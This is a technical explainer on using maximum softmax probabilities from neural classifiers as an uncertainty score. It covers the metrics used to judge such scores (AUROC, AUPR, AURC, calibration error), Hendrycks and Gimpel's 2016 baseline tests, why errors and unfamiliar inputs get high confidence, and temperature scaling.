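# Softmax Probabilities as an Uncertainty Signal in Neural Classifiers

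## What a classifier's probabilities are and how an uncertainty score is judged

A neural classifier is a neural network that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one of a fixed set of classes. Most also give each class a number between 0 and 1. These numbers add up to 1, and people read them as probabilities. The largest, called the maximum softmax probability (MSP), is the most common measure of how far to trust a prediction. For instance, a hospital might act on a prediction with an MSP of 0.99 but send one with an MSP of 0.55 to a radiologist. Whether this is wise depends on how the network produces the numbers and what the hospital needs from them.

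### From an input to a probability vector

The network passes the input through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The activations of the last hidden layer are the penultimate features. From these the network computes one score per class, the logit, by a linear formula: it multiplies each feature by a weight belonging to that class, sums the products and adds a constant. Logits can be negative or very large, so they cannot serve as probabilities. The softmax function converts them. If zₖ is the logit of class k, the probability of class k is

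pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where the sum runs over all K classes. The exponential makes each number positive, and the division makes them add up to one. The result is the probability vector.

Suppose a network classifies photographs as cat, dog or fox, and computes logits of 2, 1 and 0 for one photograph. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which sum to 11.11, so the probability vector is (0.665, 0.245, 0.090). The predicted class is cat and the MSP is 0.665. A larger logit always gives a larger probability, so the softmax never changes which class ranks first. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 give the same vector, because the common factor exp(10) cancels.

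The name "softmax" comes from Bridle's 1990 paper on speech recognition, *Training Stochastic Model Recognition Algorithms as Networks*. Bridle wanted a network's outputs to be the probabilities of the classes given the input. Networks at the time usually squashed each output separately into the range from 0 to 1, which did not make the outputs add up to one. His normalised exponential did, and he called it "soft max" because it is a smooth version of the operation that picks the largest value and discards the rest. He paired it with a score based on the logarithm of the output for the correct class, instead of the usual squared error. Other researchers had already trained networks with scores of this kind, now known as cross-entropy.

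At almost the same time, Denker and leCun argued in *Transforming Neural-Net Output Levels to Probability Distributions* for computing the probabilities outside the network. They had tried a built-in softmax and run into numerous difficulties. Instead, they treated the ten outputs of a digit-reading network as features, hoping these would be a sufficient statistic, and estimated the probabilities in a separate statistical step. This step used a "calibration" set of images, distinct from both the training set and the test set. To classify a new digit, they estimated how densely the calibration images of each class clustered around its output vector. For example, they compared the density of threes with that of fives near that point to get the probability of a three. Bridle's softmax became the standard last layer, but methods that correct a network's probabilities after training still use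 a separate calibration set.

### Why the output estimates the posterior, and why it is only an estimate

The posterior is the true probability of each class given the input. Some inputs do not determine their class, so the posterior for a photograph might be 70% cat. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of CIFAR-10H, a set of tiny photographs for which 47 to 63 people labelled each picture. Everyone agreed on some pictures, but the votes split on blurry ones.

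Training with cross-entropy moves the softmax output towards the posterior. The loss on one training example is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the correct label. If a network receives many inputs that it cannot tell apart, 70% labelled cat and 30% labelled dog, its average loss is lowest when it outputs 0.7 for cat. That loss is −0.7 log 0.7 − 0.3 log 0.3, or 0.611. The average rises to 0.693 at an output of 0.5, and to 0.765 at 0.9, where the loss on each dog is large.

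Bridle showed that the derivative of the loss with respect to the logit of class j is pⱼ − 1 if j is the correct class and pⱼ otherwise. If πⱼ is the posterior probability of class j, then over many examples with the same input, class j is correct a fraction πⱼ of the time, so the average derivative is pⱼ − πⱼ. This is zero for every class only when the output equals the posterior. Statisticians call a loss strictly proper when only the true probabilities minimize its average. The Brier score, which averages squared differences between probabilities and outcomes, is also strictly proper.

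The argument assumes unlimited data and a network that can produce any probability vector for any input, and neither assumption holds in practice. A training set rarely contains the same photograph twice, and each photograph comes with one label. The observed frequency of that label for that photograph is therefore 100%, and a flexible network can keep lowering its training loss by pushing the probability towards 1. Mucsányi and colleagues note that on a finite dataset the guarantee covers only the frequencies in that dataset, not inputs outside it. A model that is too simple can't reach the posterior even with unlimited data, for example if the true boundary between classes is curved and the model can only draw straight ones. *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) states that small datasets are far from the point where the guarantee of cross-entropy takes hold. This claim favours the rival loss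 that the paper promotes, but it is hard to dispute mathematically. How close a given network comes to the posterior has to be measured.

### The three jobs of an uncertainty score

People use the maximum softmax probability (MSP), or any other confidence score, for three purposes that are easy to confuse. Two of them only require the score to rank inputs, while the third, calibration, requires its values to be accurate.

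Misclassification detection means ranking predictions so that the wrong ones rank lowest. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means distinguishing inputs unlike the training data from inputs like it, for example a photograph of a lorry sent to a network trained only on animals. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) treats these as two related problems and tests the maximum softmax probability (MSP) on both. A network may correctly and confidently classify an OOD input, such as a cat drawn in a style absent from the training data, and low confidence may be appropriate for an ordinary but blurred photograph. Calibration is agreement between predicted probability and observed frequency, so that about 80% of predictions made at 0.8 are correct.

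The different jobs of an uncertainty score involve different sources of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the labels, as with a blurred digit that could be a 1 or a 7, and more data of the same kind does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, typically because the training data has few or no examples from some region of inputs, and more data from that region reduces it.

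One small example can illustrate all the usual measures. A classifier makes ten predictions with confidences 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and so on down to 0.90. The predictions at 0.93 and 0.91 are wrong and the other eight are right. Ten predictions are far too few to judge a real classifier, but they make the arithmetic easy to follow.

### Measuring the order: AUROC and AUPR

The AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. The example has 8 correct and 2 wrong predictions, which make 16 pairs. Six correct predictions lie above the error at 0.93 and seven lie above the error at 0.91, so 13 of the 16 pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 13/16, or 0.81. Random ordering gives 0.5 on average, and perfect ordering gives 1. *Discrimination,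 Calibration, and Ranking* (Prati and Johari, 2026) identifies this pair count with the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney statistic, a standard tool for comparing two groups by rank. The calculation is the same for OOD detection, with familiar and unfamiliar inputs in place of correct and wrong predictions.

Hendrycks and Gimpel offer a rough scale, which they call debatable, on which an AUROC of 0.81 would count as good. But AUROC does not measure how often a classifier is wrong, so one that is wrong half the time can have the same AUROC as one that is wrong 1% of the time.

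The AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, depends on how common errors are and on whether the target is errors or correct predictions. Suppose a reviewer looks for errors, starting from the lowest confidence. The prediction at 0.90 is correct, 0.91 is an error, 0.92 is correct and 0.93 is an error. Precision, the share of checked predictions that are errors, is one half each time the reviewer finds an error (1 of 2, then 2 of 4). Averaging precision over these finds, a common way to compute the area, gives an AUPR of 0.50. A random order would give about 0.20, the error rate. With correct predictions as the target, the AUPR is 0.96, but a random order would give about 0.80.

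Hendrycks and Gimpel report both the AUROC and the AUPR, because they consider the AUROC less than ideal when one group is much larger than the other. Mucsányi and colleagues recommend the AUROC, because its chance level stays at 0.5 whatever the accuracy, while the AUPR's changes. This drawback of the AUPR matters most when correct predictions are the target, since a random score already reaches an AUPR of 0.99 at 99% accuracy. When errors are the target, the AUPR is worth reporting alongside the AUROC because it reflects how many false alarms to expect, which the AUROC does not.

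### Answering some inputs and abstaining on others

The ranking is often used for selective classification, in which the system answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise abstains. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Lowering the threshold step by step through the ten predictions gives the following values.

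| Lowest confidence answered | Coverage | Errors among answers | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 down to 0.94 | 10% to 60% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.93 | 70% | 1 of 7 | 14.3% |
| 0.92 | 80% | 1 of 8 | 12.5% |
| 0.91 | 90% | 2 of 9 | 22.2% |
| 0.90 | 100% | 2 of 10 | 20.0% |

If the classifier answers only the top six, it makes no errors. This score would work well for an operator who can refer four cases in ten to a person.

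The AURC, the area under the curve of selective risk against coverage, summarises the whole curve in one number. On a finite sample, it is the average of the selective risks at coverages of 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1 (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2024, *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*). Here that average is 0.069. A random order would give 0.20 on average, and the best possible order, with both errors at the bottom, would give 0.031. Unlike the AUROC, the AURC reflects both the classifier's accuracy and the quality of the ranking.

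Zhou and colleagues also rewrite the AURC as a weighted average of the individual errors, in which each weight depends only on the prediction's rank. With ten predictions, an error ranked first has weight 1/1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10, or 2.93, and an error ranked last has weight 1/10. The first error counts about 29 times as much as the last.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, regard this as a defect. In the ten predictions, moving the two errors from 0.93 and 0.91 to 0.94 and 0.90 leaves the accuracy at 80% and the AUROC at 13/16, but worsens the AURC from 0.069 to 0.075. Traub and colleagues found a real case on the image set CIFAR-10 in which the AURC was better for the score with the lower accuracy and poorer ranking. A few confident errors caused this result, and their images turned out to be ambiguous or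 wrongly labelled, so a handful of bad labels in the test set can change the outcome of a comparison.

Their replacement, the AUGRC (area under the generalised risk-coverage curve), divides the number of errors among the answers by all inputs rather than by the answered ones. For plain right-or-wrong errors it follows from the AUROC and the accuracy:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + ½ (1 − accuracy)²

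In the example, the AUGRC is 0.1875 × 0.8 × 0.2 + ½ × 0.04 = 0.05 wherever the two errors lie, as long as the AUROC stays the same. When Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of them. Most papers still report the AURC, and when two scores differ only slightly on it, it is worth checking the most confident errors before concluding that one score is better.

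According to a theorem in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019), if two models have equal accuracy, one is better along the entire ROC curve exactly when it is better along the entire risk-coverage curve. The two measures can therefore disagree about which of two such models is better only when the models' curves cross.

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) describes an earlier AURC program that added noise by treating tied predictions as if they had an order. Ties are common because many networks output a confidence of exactly 1 for many inputs. If all ten predictions in the example had the same confidence, such a program could return an AURC anywhere from 0.031 to 0.486, depending on their order in the file. Treating the tie as a single step gives 0.20.

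### Measuring the level: calibration error

The score looks useful so far, but its values are too high. The ten confidences average 0.945, while only 80% of the predictions are correct, so the classifier is overconfident by 14.5 percentage points.

The expected calibration error (ECE) makes this comparison separately at different levels of confidence. One sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions. Mucsányi and colleagues call ten equal-width bins typical, with each bin including its upper edge. The prediction at 0.90 then falls into the bin from 0.8 to 0.9, where accuracy is 100% and the gap is 0.10. The other nine fall into the top bin, where average confidence is 0.95, accuracy is 7/9 and the gap is 0.172. The ECE is 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.9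 × 0.172, or 0.165.

The ECE depends on the bins. *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) uses 15 bins, which would put the top six predictions in one bin and the bottom four in another and raise the ECE to 0.187. A single bin would give 0.145. ECE values from papers that use different bins therefore don't measure quite the same thing. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence for each bin, which shows whether a gap between them comes from overconfidence or underconfidence.

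Mucsányi and colleagues point out that a classifier can also easily get a low ECE without knowing anything about individual inputs, by attaching its overall accuracy to every prediction. In the example, this means giving all ten predictions a confidence of 0.80. The ECE drops to zero, but the AUROC drops to 0.5 because every pair is now a tie. Halving all ten original confidences, so that they run from 0.495 down to 0.45, leaves the AUROC, AUPR and AURC unchanged, but it lowers the average confidence to 0.47 and makes the classifier badly underconfident. A good result on ranking is therefore no evidence that the level of confidence is right, or vice versa.

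Strictly proper scores such as cross-entropy and the Brier score split into a calibration error and a remainder called refinement, which measures how well the uncertainty score separates cases once it is calibrated. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) traces this split to Sanders in 1963 for the Brier score and to Bröcker in 2009 for proper scores generally. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) offers ways to estimate both parts from data.

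The split matters when someone reads a single total, such as the Brier score for whether each of the ten predictions is correct, where lower is better. The original confidences score 0.172 and the constant 0.80 scores 0.160, so the constant scores better even though it gives every prediction the same confidence. Keeping the original order but assigning 1.0 to the top six predictions and 0.5 to the bottom four lowers the score to 0.100. Those two levels were chosen by looking at the labels, and ten labels are too few to expect the levels to hold for the next ten predictions. Such a correction needs a larger set of labelled examples not used in training, like the one Denker and leCun set aside.

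## The maximum-probability baseline and its 2016 tests

Ranking predictions by MSP needs no such correction. In 2016 Hendrycks and Gimpel measured how good the uncorrected ranking is. The idea of withholding an answer when a classifier is unsure was older, and *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) traces it to Chow's "reject option" in pattern recognition. Hendrycks and Gimpel added a common set of tests, on images, text and speech, for a score that can be computed from any softmax classifier. They called the score a baseline and said they hoped others would beat it. They published the work at the 2017 International Conference on Learning Representations.

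### How the tests work

The procedure starts from an ordinary trained classifier, with no changes for error detection. The experimenter runs it on a test set, records the predicted class and the maximum softmax probability (MSP) for each example, and uses the true labels to separate correct predictions from wrong ones. The AUROC and the AUPR then measure how well the MSP distinguishes the two groups. The test labels are needed only for this evaluation, so a deployed system can compute the MSP without them. This takes almost no extra computation because the network already produces the probabilities.

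Hendrycks and Gimpel computed the AUPR twice, once with correct predictions as the target and once with errors. For errors, they ranked the examples by negative MSP, so the least confident predictions came first. The AUROC is the same either way.

For OOD detection, the two groups are familiar inputs, which come from the training dataset's own test set, and unfamiliar inputs, which come from another dataset or a noise generator. In some tests, none of the classifier's classes fits the unfamiliar input, as when a digit classifier receives a letter. In others, the classes still apply, as when a classifier trained on film reviews receives a product review, which can also be positive or negative.

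The OOD figures look somewhat better than they otherwise would because the familiar group leaves out misclassified examples. Hendrycks and Gimpel state this restriction when describing their method, although their section on images refers to all test examples. The base rates they report fit the narrower group. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both have 10,000 test images, yet familiar images make up 49% of the mixture with random noise for CIFAR-10 and 43% for CIFAR-100, where the network makes more errors. Leaving out misclassified images makes the task easier because they tend to have a low MSP.

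### The classifiers and the data

For images, Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a small network with three layers of 256 units on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They trained a much deeper residual network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes.

Most of the text classifiers were simpler. One labelled IMDB film reviews as positive or negative by averaging a learned vector for each word and applying a linear formula to the average. Others sorted newsgroup posts and Reuters news stories by subject. These classifiers learned from only some of the subjects (15 of 20 newsgroups, 6 of 8 subjects in one Reuters dataset and 40 of 52 in another), and the rest served as unfamiliar inputs. Two taggers assigned a part of speech to each word. One, a recurrent network, learned from *Wall Street Journal* articles, and the other learned from only 1,000 tweets.

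The speech system was also a recurrent network, trained on the TIMIT collection of recordings. It appeared only in the OOD tests. A transcription can differ from the correct one by any number of edits, so transcriptions don't divide cleanly into right and wrong.

### Detecting errors

The table gives the results for misclassification detection, in percent, with the chance level of each AUPR in brackets.

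| Task | Classes | Error rate | AUROC | AUPR for errors (chance) | Mean MSP on wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 10 | 1.7 | 97 | 48 (1.7) | 86 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 10 | 5.0 | 93 | 43 (5) | 80 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 100 | 20.7 | 87 | 62 (21) | 66 |
| IMDB film reviews | 2 | 11.9 | 82 | 36 (12) | 74 |
| Newsgroup subjects | 15 | 7.3 | 89 | 42 (7.3) | 53 |
| Reuters subjects, small set | 6 | 2.5 | 89 | 35 (2.5) | 77 |
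| Reuters subjects, large set | 40 | 7.6 | 91 | 45 (7.6) | 62 |
| *Wall Street Journal* tagging | 45 | 3.7 | 96 | 51 (3.7) | 71 |
| Tweet tagging | 25 | 12.6 | 89 | 53 (13) | 69 |

Every AUROC is far above chance, and a significance test confirmed this for each task. On the three image sets, the AUROC falls as the error rate rises, but the text results don't follow that pattern. The small Reuters classifier misclassifies 2.5% of stories and has the same AUROC as the tweet tagger, which mislabels 12.6% of words.

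On CIFAR-10, the MSP detects errors with an AUROC of 93% but an AUPR of only 43%, because correct predictions far outnumber errors. The network got 9,504 of the 10,000 test images right and 496 wrong. An AUROC of 93% means that, averaged over the errors, 7% of the correct predictions have a lower MSP than the error does. That is about 665 correct predictions, more than the total number of errors, so a reviewer who starts from the lowest MSP will find many correct predictions among the errors. The AUPR is more than eight times the chance level of 5%, but averaged over recall levels, more than half of the flagged predictions are false alarms.

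Gogulapati reports results for a more recent network, an 18-layer residual network that classifies 92.92% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The AUROC of its MSP is 92.3, close to the figure from 2016. Rejecting the 1,000 least confident predictions catches 425 of the 708 errors but also discards 575 correct predictions. The 5,000 most confident predictions contain only 8 errors. These results come from a single training run, but they illustrate how the same score can be excellent for choosing predictions to accept automatically and still flag more correct predictions than errors when used to detect mistakes.

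The CIFAR-100 network has a lower AUROC than the CIFAR-10 network but a higher AUPR, at 62, because it makes errors four times as often. Its AUPR is only three times its chance level, compared with more than eight times for the CIFAR-10 network.

### What the confidence on errors shows

Beside each result, Hendrycks and Gimpel report the mean MSP on wrong predictions as a warning. It is 86% on MNIST and 80% on CIFAR-10. The number of classes affects how to read these figures because it sets the lowest possible MSP. With two classes the minimum is 50%, so the mean of 74% on wrongly classified film reviews is about halfway up the possible range. With 100 classes the minimum is 1%, yet the mean on wrong CIFAR-100 predictions is 66%.

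These means do not by themselves prove that the classifiers are overconfident. A perfectly calibrated classifier also makes confident errors, since one in five of its predictions at 0.8 is wrong. If such a classifier gives 90% of images an MSP of 0.99 and the other 10% an MSP of 0.60, it is wrong on 1% of the first group and 40% of the second. Its overall error rate is then 4.9%, about the same as the CIFAR-10 network's. Its mean MSP on errors is (0.009 × 0.99 + 0.04 × 0.60) / 0.049, or 0.67. A fairly high mean on errors is therefore compatible with perfect calibration, although 80% is higher than the mean in this example.

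A proper test for overconfidence compares the mean MSP over all predictions with the accuracy. Hendrycks and Gimpel's tables give the mean only for wrong and unfamiliar examples, which is not enough for this comparison. Gogulapati reports a mean MSP of 0.981 and an accuracy of 92.4% on 1,000 images the network had not trained on. That network is overconfident by 5.7 percentage points, even though its MSPs rank its predictions well.

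### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Unfamiliar inputs provide more direct evidence. If a digit classifier receives random noise, no digit is correct, so any high probability is misplaced. The next table shows some of the out-of-distribution (OOD) results, again in percent.

| Training data | Unfamiliar inputs | AUROC | Mean MSP on unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of scenes | 95 | 72 |
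| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 97 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of scenes | 91 | 56 |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 88 | 77 |
| MNIST digits | Handwritten characters | 96 | 86 |
| MNIST digits | Printed characters | 85 | 92 |
| MNIST digits | Gaussian noise | 90 | 91 |
| IMDB film reviews | Product reviews | 95 | 62 |
| 15 newsgroups | 5 other newsgroups | 75 | 65 |
| *Wall Street Journal* | Tweets | 80 | 81 |
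| *Wall Street Journal* | Weblogs | 61 | 93 |
| English speech | Chinese speech | 85 | 64 |

Gaussian noise images look like static because each pixel is set independently at random. The MNIST network still gave them a mean MSP of 91%, higher than its mean of 86% on the real digits it misclassified. The CIFAR-100 network also had a higher mean MSP on noise (77%) than on its own errors (66%) or on real photographs of unfamiliar scenes (56%). Complete uncertainty among 100 classes would correspond to a probability of 1% for each.

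The mean of 91% also implies that more than half of the noise images scored above 0.8. If only half had, the mean could not have exceeded 0.90, even if every image in that half scored 1 and the rest scored 0.8. An operator who considered 80% reasonably sure and accepted every prediction above it would have accepted most of the noise images as digits.

The AUROC of 90 on the same test is compatible with this, because a familiar digit still had a higher MSP than a noise image in about nine out of ten random pairs. The MSPs of familiar digits must therefore be mostly very close to 1, and a threshold that is also very close to 1 can separate much of the noise from them. Hendrycks and Gimpel argue that statistics of the MSP on correct or familiar examples are often sufficient to detect errors and unfamiliar inputs, although the probability is "a misleading confidence proxy when viewed in isolation".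 In practice, this means choosing the threshold from the scores of known examples rather than taking a probability of 0.8 or 0.9 at face value.

The misplaced-confidence problem is that a softmax classifier can assign a high probability to a class when its prediction is wrong or when no class is right, and the mistake can't be detected from that probability alone. Hendrycks and Gimpel attributed the problem to the exponential in the softmax, which can turn small additions to a logit into large changes in the probabilities. They cited earlier observations of poor confidence values, going back to the 1990s. They slightly overstated the problem when they put the mean MSP on unfamiliar images above 75%, since their own results for photographs of scenes were 72% for the CIFAR-10 network and 56% for the CIFAR-100 network. Their more surprising finding was how well the same probabilities rank inputs.

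### Where the ranking was weak

For the tagger trained on the *Wall Street Journal*, the MSP barely distinguished words in weblogs from words in newspaper articles. The AUROC was 61, and the mean MSP on the weblog words was 93%. Hendrycks and Gimpel marked this case as unusually close to the training data. The tagger also scores each word separately, and a common word such as "the" is usually the same part of speech in both sources. High confidence in the tag may be appropriate for many of these words, which would make the result a failure of OOD detection but not necessarily of error detection. Tweets differ more from newspaper prose, and the AUROC for them was 80.

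The newsgroup result was similar, with an AUROC of 75. The unfamiliar posts came from the same collection as the familiar ones and differed only in subject. But the same test on Reuters stories gave much higher AUROCs, 92 for the small set of subjects and 95 for the large one, so unfamiliar subjects are not always hard to detect.

The speech test needed an adjustment before it worked well. At each moment of a recording, the network predicts either a phone (a unit of speech sound) or a "blank" symbol. Its training method makes it predict blanks most of the time, with high confidence, so an MSP computed in the usual way would mostly measure confidence in blanks. Hendrycks and Gimpel left the blank's logit out of the softmax and took the largest of the remaining probabilities. With this change, the AUROC was between 98 and 100 for recordings mixed with eight kinds of background noise, such as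 a restaurant or a passing train. The noise more than doubled the number of transcription errors, although a human listener could still follow the speech.

### Using the whole vector instead of its maximum

In a footnote, Hendrycks and Gimpel report a check on whether the maximum discards something useful. They replaced the MSP with the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the probability vector and the uniform distribution, which gives every class the same probability. This divergence measures how far the vector is from complete indecision, and it uses all K probabilities. With p for the probability vector, it is

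Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ / (1/K)) = log K + Σₖ pₖ log pₖ = log K − entropy

For the cat, dog and fox photograph with probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, the entropy is 0.83 and log 3 is 1.10, so the divergence is 0.27. Since log K is the same for every input, ranking by high divergence gives the same order as ranking by low entropy.

The AUROCs and AUPRs from this score were highly correlated with those from the MSP. The footnote gives no numbers, but Gogulapati later found a similar result on CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 92.33 for entropy and 92.30 for the MSP. The interval for the difference, computed by resampling the test images, included zero. So on these tasks, the largest probability alone worked about as well as this way of combining all the probabilities.

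### The abnormality module

In their last experiments, Hendrycks and Gimpel looked for useful information in the network beyond the softmax probabilities. They added a decoder, a second set of layers that reconstructs the input from the classifier's internal activations. They trained the classifier and decoder together on familiar examples and then froze both. On top they trained an "abnormality module", a few further layers whose input includes the squared difference between the original input and its reconstruction. The module outputs a number between 0 and 1 for how normal the input is. Its training examples were clean familiar inputs, labelled normal, and artificially distorted copies, labelled abnormal. The reasoning is that a decoder trained on familiar inputs should reconstruct unfamiliar ones in an unusual way, even when the classifier's probabilities look ordinary.

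They tested this on speech with a different network, which predicts the phone in the middle frame of an 11-frame window of sound. To train the module, they distorted recordings with white, pink and brown noise, which are generic kinds of hiss and rumble. The test recordings contained real background noise. The average AUROC over these and a set of Chinese recordings rose from 80 with the MSP to 97 with the module. It rose from 75 to 100 for airport noise, from 68 to 95 for restaurant noise, and from 79 to 90 for Chinese speech.

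The MSP did poorly on this network because the noise hardly affected the predictions. The network chose the wrong phone for 29.7% of frames on the normal test set and 30.4% on distorted recordings. The earlier recurrent network made more than twice as many errors under noise, and there the MSP detected the noise almost perfectly. This suggests that the MSP falls on an unfamiliar input mainly when the unfamiliarity disturbs the choice between classes. It can therefore stay high on a noisy recording that the network handles well, which is fine for a user who only wants to catch errors but a problem for one who wants to know that a microphone has moved from an office to an airport.

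On MNIST the average AUROC rose from 93 to 100. Both comparisons give the module an advantage, because Hendrycks and Gimpel trained it on examples of abnormal inputs, while the MSP comes from a classifier trained without them. For MNIST, the training distortions included Gaussian noise, which was also one of the five test sets. The experiment is early evidence that a network and its input contain information about unfamiliarity that the MSP misses, but it does not show how much of the improvement came from that information and how much from the extra training. It also covers only unfamiliar inputs, and the module may not help find errors on familiar ones.

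Hendrycks and Gimpel ended by suggesting other signals, including how far an input lies from other examples of its predicted class. Later researchers developed this idea into a family of detectors based on distances between penultimate-layer features.

### The baseline since 2016

Because networks change, Hendrycks and Gimpel advised later researchers to compute the MSP on their own classifiers and compare new methods with that result instead of treating the paper's figures as fixed targets. They also asked researchers to report the classifier's accuracy alongside the AUROC and AUPR, because a classifier that is always wrong gets a perfect AUPR for errors. Researchers still use this procedure, although the numbers above come from the small networks of 2016.

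Several early successors kept the MSP as their score but changed how the network was trained or how the MSP was computed. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021), which Hendrycks co-wrote, lists the MSP first among the OOD methods it reviews. ODIN, which comes later in the list, slightly alters the input and rescales the logits before computing the MSP. Outlier exposure, also later in the list, trains the network to give near-uniform probabilities on an extra dataset of unfamiliar examples, then uses the MSP as the score at test time.

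Recent work on OOD detection mostly uses the MSP as a reference point. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger's *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 detectors, including the MSP, on 56 versions of one image classifier and found that none was best throughout. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant-disease classifiers, uses the negative MSP as the baseline for all the other methods. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 82.5 for the MSP of a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with values from 71.8 on the hardest of five unfamiliar sets to 89.9 on the easiest. Hendrycks and Gimpel's image tests gave AUROCs between 85 and 99. The comparison is loose because the networks and training data differ, but the hardest modern sets contain objects that resemble the training classes, and random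 noise is no longer a demanding test.

For text, *Adapting Feature Attenuation to NLP* (2026) describes the MSP as one of the most widely used baselines for recognising unknown classes. In its tests, the language models BERT and GPT-2 sorted scientific abstracts into 176 subjects, and a newer score had no clear advantage over the MSP.

Researchers still use the MSP to detect misclassifications, not only as a baseline for comparison. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) calls it the "canonical baseline for failure prediction" and combines it with a new detector. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) changes the training of classifiers that recognise actions from several kinds of input, such as video and sound, but still uses the MSP to decide which predictions to reject. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information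 Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) recommends the MSP or the logit margin for detecting errors on clean data.

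## Why wrong and unfamiliar inputs get high probabilities

Many misclassified and unfamiliar inputs get high MSPs partly because of the exponential in the softmax, which Hendrycks and Gimpel blamed. The training loss, the behaviour of common network units on extreme inputs, and the loss of information in deep layers also contribute. The cause matters in practice because rescaling the probabilities corrects some of these errors but not others.

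### How the exponential turns modest gaps into near-certainty

With two classes, the MSP depends only on the logit margin g, the gap between the two logits:

MSP = 1 / (1 + exp(−g))

Each extra unit of margin multiplies the odds in favour of the top class by 2.72. The same margin gives a lower MSP when there are more classes, because softmax divides by a sum over all of them. The table shows the MSP when all classes below the top one have equal logits.

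| Logit margin | 2 classes | 10 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.232 | 0.003 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.691 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.943 | 0.129 |
| 7 | 0.999 | 0.992 | 0.523 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.9996 | 0.957 |

A margin of 10 is enough for near-certainty even among a thousand classes, and the network's architecture does not stop logits from growing large enough to produce such a margin. With two classes, a margin of about 17 makes the MSP round to exactly 1 in 32-bit floating point.

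This steepness makes it easy for a network to express high confidence when the evidence supports it. If the posterior for a photograph really is 0.99 cat and 0.01 dog, the network needs a margin of only 4.6 to express it. A high probability is a mistake only when the margin is too wide for the evidence, but the exponential can then make the implied chance of error far too low. A network that computes a margin of 5 where 2 would be right outputs 0.993 instead of 0.881, which understates its chance of error by a factor of almost 18.

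### How training widens the gaps

As long as a network classifies its training examples correctly, widening the margins between its logits lowers the cross-entropy loss. For example, if the photograph's logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and fox are all multiplied by the same number greater than 1, the predicted class is still cat. The loss falls if the photograph shows a cat and rises if it shows a dog or a fox.

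| Logits | MSP | Loss if the label is cat | Loss if the label is dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | 0.665 | 0.408 | 1.408 |
| (4, 2, 0) | 0.867 | 0.143 | 2.143 |
| (10, 5, 0) | 0.993 | 0.007 | 5.007 |

A large network can often classify every training example correctly. After that, only the falling column applies, and larger logits always lower the training loss. The network still misclassifies some new data. If the label is cat for 80% of new photographs with these logits and dog for 20%, the average loss is 0.608 in the first row, 0.543 in the second and 1.007 in the third. A moderate scale is therefore best for new data, but the training set has no misclassified examples left to stop the logits from growing.

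Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, trained a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-100. Late in training, its test cross-entropy got worse while its test error fell from 29% to 27%. They interpreted this as a tradeoff in which the network's classifications became more accurate and its probabilities less accurate.

They also compared that network with LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s. LeNet's average confidence on CIFAR-100 was close to its accuracy, while the residual network was more accurate but much too confident. In further experiments, calibration error grew with depth, width and the use of batch normalisation, which standardises the activations inside the network. It shrank with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which fits the explanation above because smaller weights produce smaller logits. More weight decay kept improving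 calibration well past the point where accuracy was best, so an engineer who tunes only for accuracy will tend to use too little for good calibration. Guo and colleagues say they cannot claim that any of these factors causes miscalibration.

### Temperature scaling

The repair they recommend undoes the inflation with one number. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by a temperature T before the softmax:

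pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A T above 1 lowers the MSP, and a T below 1 raises it. The engineer keeps the trained network fixed, computes its logits on a held-out validation set, and picks the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy. This works because the network misclassifies some validation examples, and wide margins on those examples raise the cross-entropy, which no longer happens on the training set.

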